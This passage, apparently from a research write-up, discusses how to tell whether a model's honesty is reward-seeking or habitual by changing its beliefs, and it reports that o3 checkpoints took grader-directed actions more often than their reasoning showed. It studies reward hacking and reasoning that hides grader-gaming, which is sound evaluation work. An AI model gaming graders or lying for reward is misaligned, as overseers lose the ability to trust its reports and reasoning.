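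If the new belief makes no difference, the model probably isn't choosing honesty for the sake of reward. But past rewards may still have made honesty a habit, so telling which kind of honesty the model has also requires an estimate of how much reward a lie would get. If the model stays honest whatever it believes, on prompts where a lie would get more reward, its honesty is dynamics-based and may be harder to dislodge than a mistaken belief.

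Reading the model's reasoning is not an adequate substitute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Testing a model by changing its beliefs also has limits. On some tasks, the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them, so unchanged behaviour may only mean that the model didn't recall the new belief. A result on coding tasks may not hold in conversation. The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, because both would do whatever they believed the grader rewarded.
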